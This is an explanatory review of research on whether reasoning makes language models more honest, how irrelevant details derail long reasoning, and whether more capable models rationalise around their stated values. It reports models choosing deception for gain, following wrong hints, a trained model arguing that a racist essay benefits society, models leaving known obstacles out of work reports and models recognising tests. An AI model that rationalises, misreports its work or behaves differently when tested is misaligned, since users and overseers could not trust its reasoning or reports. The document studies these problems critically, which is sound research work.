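Reasoning also tends to make models recommend honesty more often. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between an honest and a deceptive action, where being honest meant giving something up. In one case, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

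The researchers read the probabilities of the two options either immediately or after asking the model to deliberate, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length. They tested Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion, Olmo 3 at 7 billion, and Gemini 3 Flash.

Reasoning before answering increased honesty across the model families and sizes, and longer reasoning generally increased it further. The open models already favoured honesty in about 80% of cases without reasoning, so that share could rise by at most about 20 percentage points. The paper graphs the gains but gives no overall figure. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

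This experiment measures honesty under temptation rather than resistance to distraction, because losing a raise is a real consequence of telling the truth, not an irrelevant detail. More reasoning did generally improve robustness in one respect, by reducing the models' bias towards whichever option came last.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain in honesty to honest answers being more stable than deceptive ones. When they reworded the case, ran it again or added random noise to the model's internal activations, deceptive answers flipped more often than honest ones. They suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller, more fragile regions of the model's possible internal states, so writing out reasoning tends to move the model from those regions into the honest ones.

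Simple probability could produce much of the same pattern, even without fragile regions. If a model answers honestly 80% of the time in a given case, a second run will reverse an honest answer 20% of the time and a deceptive one 80% of the time. The researchers' stronger evidence comes from blending the internal states behind two honest answers or two deceptive ones. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer stayed the same along every path between honest states and 84% of paths between deceptive ones. In Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 100% and 50%. But in Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, the answer stayed the same along every path until the researchers added noise, so the fragile-region explanation may not hold equally for all models.

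They also argue that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the effect. A second model read Gemma 27B's reasoning, cut off before the decision, and predicted the answer. It was right for 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, which they call no better than chance. But half of the texts led to each answer, so the second model's predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time (53/56). The reasoning clearly contained some information about the answer, and the second model probably predicted honesty when a text seemed balanced.

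Telling the model to deliberate often moved it towards honesty before it had written any reasoning, so part of the gain may come from the instruction itself.

### Longer reasoning and irrelevant details

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning can increase distraction comes from tasks with no moral content. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits they have if they have an apple and an orange. The correct answer was always two, but the questions also included irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code.

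Models answered the version with probability statements almost perfectly when they did little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on this version fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, and its accuracy on the version with computer code fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy on the code version rose when the researchers asked for more reasoning. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. A model that did this with Dana's case might treat the fish as relevant.

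In one test, the researchers asked for more reasoning and set a larger budget. In a second, they collected five answers per question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it did not fall this way when they asked for more reasoning.

Ranking answers by length cannot show that length causes errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes another possible explanation, that a model that starts on a wrong path writes more as it tries to correct the mistake. The results for Claude Opus 4 are more convincing because its accuracy fell in both tests. Even in those results, telling a model to think harder about two pieces of fruit may suggest that the question contains a trick.

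When models reasoned for longer, they stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added to the problems. When they had to predict grades, longer reasoning led several of them to rely on plausible but misleading details. Although examples can also mislead a model, adding a few worked examples here largely corrected the problem.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) later found a broader decline. Longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks when the prompt contained distractors, but without distractors accuracy rose with length on two of the four. This suggests that distractors change whether extra reasoning helps. But the researchers again ranked answers by length, and distractors made the answers longer, so the longest ones may simply be those in which the model had already gone wrong.

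The effect of reasoning may also depend on a model's size. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models ignore stray instructions inside reference texts. Without reasoning, larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones. Reasoning lowered performance further in dense models with up to about 32 billion parameters, which use every parameter for each token, and helped only in larger mixture-of-experts models. Models are more likely to obey a stray instruction than to consider a smell, so this pattern may not carry over to moral distractions.

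## Do more capable models argue their way around their stated values?

There is little evidence that more capable models are more likely to justify acting against values they state. One study found the worst mismatches between reasons and choices in mid-sized models. In another, a frontier model followed wrong hints more often than a weak one, but only on the longest of a set of mathematics problems. Developers report that newer models mostly keep to their stated principles better than older ones, but these comparisons don't measure how often a violation comes with a false justification.

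### How to test for rationalisation

A model argues its way around a stated value when it endorses the value, acts against it, and gives a justification that did not drive its choice. A model might say that honesty matters more than avoiding awkwardness, then advise Dana to say nothing about the scratched bicycle because the damage is trivial.

To establish that the model endorses the value, a researcher should ask about it separately and in terms that apply to the case. If the case involves a tiny scratch, the researcher should ask whether people should own up to damage even when it is minor, because "honesty matters" is compatible with silence about the scratch. The model's choice must then clearly conflict with the value it stated, and keep doing so when the researcher repeats the prompt, because a single answer could be noise. Even a repeated conflict may not show that the model is arguing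 its way around honesty, since it may be balancing honesty against another value, such as kindness.

The hardest part is showing that the justification did not drive the choice. A model that had weighed Dana's case carefully and one that was only trying to please her could both argue that the damage was trivial, so a plausible argument is no evidence of rationalisation. Researchers have to change the case and compare the model's answers. If they make the damage serious and the model still recommends silence, now because the bicycle was old, its choice did not depend on the damage being trivial. But triviality might have been one of two sufficient reasons, so they should also look for another cause. Suppose Dana had said that she would rather keep quiet. If deleting that remark reverses the advice, and the model had not mentioned it in its justification, the model was probably rationalising.

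In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran a test of this kind on multiple-choice questions about science, algebra and common sense. They gave each question to Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They classed a model's reasoning as motivated if it chose B without the hint and A with it, and as resistant if it chose B both times. Models rarely switched to an option other than the hinted one, so random variation can't explain most of the changes.

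The researchers then looked at answers whose reasoning never mentioned the hint. They trained a program to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted option, using the model's internal activations from before it had written any reasoning. The program did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the full reasoning to read. The hint had therefore partly determined some answers before the model began writing its reasoning.

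Gemma, the smallest of the three models, had the most cases of motivated reasoning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models were more prone to it, but the models come from different developers and the questions are not about morality. Hints also worked better on common-sense questions than on algebra, so a weaker model may follow more hints because it is less sure of its answers.

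### Stated values and actual advice

Several studies test the first two parts of the claim by comparing the values models state with what they advise or choose. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which of ten broad values, such as security and achievement, they would encourage when advising a user on a particular dilemma. The models then wrote their advice, either immediately or after a four-step analysis, and another model judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

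The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values on 500 dilemmas. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the match between stated values and actions in three of the four models and raised it in the newest, Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that sounds principled but does not bring a model's actions into line with its values.

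The effect is smaller than that name suggests. The researchers also scored each value as 1 if the model encouraged it, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it discouraged it. With *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>10</sub> for the stated values and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>10</sub> for those in the advice, the distance between them is

D = (|v<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>| + … + |v<sub>10</sub> − a<sub>10</sub>|) / 20

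Across all 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.1685 without reasoning and 0.1785 with it. Multiplying by 20 gives total differences of 3.4 and 3.6 steps across the ten values, so reasoning added about a fifth of a step per dilemma.

Omission may explain much of the remaining gap. The researchers count a value as neutral when the advice doesn't mention it, so a model that would encourage achievement but leaves it out appears inconsistent. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and excitement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, which is not the same as acting against them.

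Models' choices match their declared values poorly, and so do people's. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares ten frontier models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The correlation between the two averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people. Every pair of models made almost identical choices overall, with correlations of at least 0.99, so any difference in behaviour between the more and less capable models would be small.

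Evidence from model families mildly suggests that more capable models do not argue their way around their stated values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) presented models with everyday dilemmas twice, the second time naming the values behind each action. Larger Llama 3 and Qwen2 models usually made the same choice both times more often than smaller ones. If larger models were acting against values they endorsed, naming those values should have changed more of their choices. But a model that ignored the named values would also make the same choice both times.

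### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the moral reasons models give match the actions they choose. Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. The models ranged from Ministral 8B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Each model answered directly, after reasoning step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher.

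Another model then assigned each answer to one of six stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, to other people's expectations and to rules at stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles such as rights and human dignity at stages 5 and 6. The researchers put 86% of the models' answers at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for human adults.

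Larger models scored slightly higher, but size explained only 5% of the variation in scores. Average scores ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B, and Ministral 8B averaged 5.17 despite being smaller than Qwen3-32B. The effect of size was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the test treated 234 scores as independent when they came from only 13 models. The researchers also had to place Claude and GPT-4o in size groups, although their developers have not disclosed their sizes.

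The type of training had no significant effect overall. Among the largest models, those trained to reason scored higher, but that difference depends heavily on Qwen3-235B, since the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored lower than DeepSeek V3.1 (5.33 against 5.50).

Kasat and colleagues call their interpretation "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. But stage scoring may measure little more than vocabulary. Developers train models to give answers that people rate as ethical, and such answers tend to mention rights, fairness and dignity, which also mark Kohlberg's highest stages. The researchers accept that this may make their argument circular.

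The paper offers Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial check because its training concentrated on programming. It reports that the model has a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stage scores than comparable general models. But Qwen3-30B Coder averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of almost the same size. Three judge models gave similar average scores, but all three had the same kind of training as the models they judged, and no human raters checked their scores.

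The paper's figures also conflict. In one table, 10% of all answers are at stage 4, but a breakdown by model shows stage 4 answers only from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of all answers. The general finding that models of every size use high-stage language still holds despite these problems, but small differences between models are unreliable.

The study's closest evidence on rationalisation concerns what the researchers call moral decoupling, in which a model gives a stage 5 or 6 justification for an action they associate with stage 3 or 4. Reasons and actions were strongly associated overall (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61). The largest mismatches were in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, all in the middle of the size range. The smallest were in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest models, both trained to reason.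 If more capable models argued around their principles more often, these two should have had some of the largest mismatches.

However, the mismatches are probably not failures. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices, and a person can refuse on principle to steal the drug in his Heinz dilemma. In one analysis, researchers treat breaking a rule as the choice that fits high-stage reasoning. But in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, nearly all models followed the rule and chose honesty, and respect for the patient's autonomy is a good high-stage reason to do so.

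Models nearly always made the same choice in four of the six dilemmas. Differences in their choices must therefore come mostly from the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas, on which each model gave at most 18 answers. The study did not vary the dilemmas to find out what drove the choices. It did show that the mismatches occur without user pressure, unlike the deliberative sycophancy that Tennant and colleagues described.

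### A wrong hint in mathematics

The most direct evidence that capability can help a model rationalise comes from mathematics. In an appendix to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) added wrong hints to the 100 longest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-3.5 followed none of the hints, while GPT-5.1 followed eight.

Chang's explanation is that a model needs some ability to connect its own working plausibly to a wrong answer. If the correct answer is 42 and the hint is 48, the model has to find a believable extra step that adds 6. GPT-3.5 solved only 43 of the 100 problems, so it may have lacked the ability to direct its working towards a particular number.

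GPT-3.5 followed many more hints on 500 easier problems, which fits this explanation. The next table gives the share of wrong hints each model followed. In the rows marked "checked", a second model reviewed the answer and could send it back for another attempt.

| Problems | Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 longest | Instructed reasoning | 0% | – | 8% |
| 100 longest | Reasoning, checked | 0% | 0–1% | 3–4% |
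| 500 easier | Direct answer | 68% | 44% | – |
| 500 easier | Ordinary reasoning | 87% | 54.5% | – |
| 500 easier | Instructed reasoning | – | – | 11.4% |
| 500 easier | Reasoning, checked | 24–32% | 0.2–1.2% | 0.2–0.4% |

On the longest problems, the more capable models followed slightly more hints, but on the easier problems they followed far fewer with every method compared. The difference between 0 and 8 out of 100 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.007), but it is small compared with the drop from 68% to 44% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The results for the longest problems are therefore not representative of the whole set.

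The bridging explanation also has gaps. Copying the hinted number takes no mathematical ability, and GPT-3.5 clearly could do it on the easier problems. Chang describes earlier trials in which a model argued against the user's suggestion in its reasoning but still gave it as the final answer, with no steps connecting the two. Reading GPT-5.1's eight failures would show whether it invented false steps to reach the hinted number or only switched to it at the end.

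It is unclear whether the same mechanism would favour capable models in moral cases. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so any reasoning that leads to another answer must contain a mistake. In Dana's case, a model can reach either verdict by giving a little more weight to honesty or to kindness, without saying anything false. That should be easy for small models too, so a capable model may have less of an advantage. Even in mathematics, the comparison could not isolate the effect of capability, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 also differ in age, training and purpose.

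### When training conflicts with principles

Howe and Carroll found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) that training can make a model argue its way around principles it has been told to follow. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a habit, then prompted it with a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite. In one of the five settings, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests and then told it to consider the risks of doing so. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending safe options, risky options, immediate benefits or delayed benefits, and then asked for the reverse.

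In each of ten rounds of training, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as good and bad examples. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the model's reasoning on new cases, using a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 responses and gave the same score as Gemini on 27 and a score within one point on 46.

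As training went on, the model followed the constitution less in every setting and used more motivated reasoning. In one response, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

This experiment is better evidence of rationalisation than a mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices, because the researchers know what changed the model's behaviour. When they rewarded safe recommendations, the model interpreted a constitution that favoured risk as supporting safety, and when they rewarded risky ones, it did the reverse. The rewards explain both results, but the model didn't mention them in its justifications.

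The researchers distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. If a model considers only reasons for Dana to keep quiet and writes them down accurately, its reasoning is faithful but motivated, which means it is rationalising even though it reports its reasoning truthfully. If it weighs both sides fairly but writes an account that doesn't match how it decided, its reasoning is unfaithful but not motivated.

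The design made rationalisation somewhat more likely, because in four of the settings the prompt asked the model for its own view of the right answer before it worked through the principles. When the researchers told the model to apply the principles directly, it complied more often, but compliance still declined with training in most settings. They ran each experiment once, with about 60 test cases per setting.

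Howe and Carroll's experiment shows that a model with 8 billion parameters is already capable enough to rationalise, but they tested only one model, so their results don't show whether larger models do this more. The principles also came from the prompt, and the researchers did not check whether the model endorsed them. They point out that no leading developer is likely to train a model entirely on examples that conflict with its principles, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples did.

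### Comparisons between generations

The broadest comparisons of newer and older models come from system cards, the reports developers publish on the testing of a new model. Anthropic tests how well its Claude models follow its constitution, a document describing the values and character it wants them to have. This test addresses the question more directly than most benchmarks because it compares a model's behaviour with principles the developer has stated in advance.

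Most of the results favour the newer and more capable models. *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 15 aspects of behaviour, including honesty and staying grounded when someone challenges the model's values. Mythos Preview beat Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on eight and was statistically tied with the best of the three on the other seven.

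Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered to the constitution better and was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but was less aligned overall than the company's more capable recent models. At release, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far and said that it scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution.

Later results are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic's products use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate security work more often than the others, so a general shift towards helping, rather than rationalisation, could explain both results.

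OpenAI's models show similarly mixed results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. These omissions are a lapse in honesty, but they don't by themselves show that the models argued that honesty permits them.

Comparisons like these are limited because developers test their own models and sometimes change the tests. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix, so scores from different reports may not be comparable. Newer models may also behave better partly because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it might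 be in a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

Despite good test scores, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The change reflects greater uncertainty rather than a measured rate of violations.

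None of these results shows what drove a model's choices. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. That helps predict its behaviour, but a model that had rationalised a choice would also write reasoning that matched that choice.

### Fewer violations, better arguments

A newer model could violate its stated values less often but justify its violations more convincingly. Suppose an older model violates its values in 10% of cases and justifies 30% of those violations convincingly, while a newer model violates its values in 2% of cases and justifies 80% of those violations convincingly. Users would then see a convincingly justified violation in 3% of cases with the older model and 1.6% with the newer one.

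The newer model is safer overall in this example. Even if it justified every violation convincingly, its violation rate would still be only 2%. But someone who checks for violations by reading the model's arguments would miss 80% of the newer model's violations, compared with 30% of the older one's.

The system cards offer some evidence that violations are becoming rarer, with Opus 5.5 as a partial exception. There is less evidence that justifications are becoming more convincing. *MOREBENCH* found that the largest model in a family did not write the best-scoring moral reasoning. In the study by Blandfort and colleagues, GPT-5.2 often denied that a cue had influenced it. This suggests that frontier models can misreport their reasons, but the study did not test whether older models do so less.

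Researchers could ask several sizes of one model family which values they endorse, then give each model cases in which a user wants it to break one of those values. They would record how often each model breaks the value, and how often its justification leaves out the user's wishes even though the model would have chosen differently without them. People who did not know which model wrote each justification could then rate how convincing it was.

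Even if newer models violated their stated values less often overall, we still wouldn't know how much to trust them, because some violations are more serious than others. People give more capable models longer tasks and more access to their files and accounts. One well-argued violation by a model that can send money or delete records may do more harm than many bad answers about a minor matter such as a scratched bicycle.
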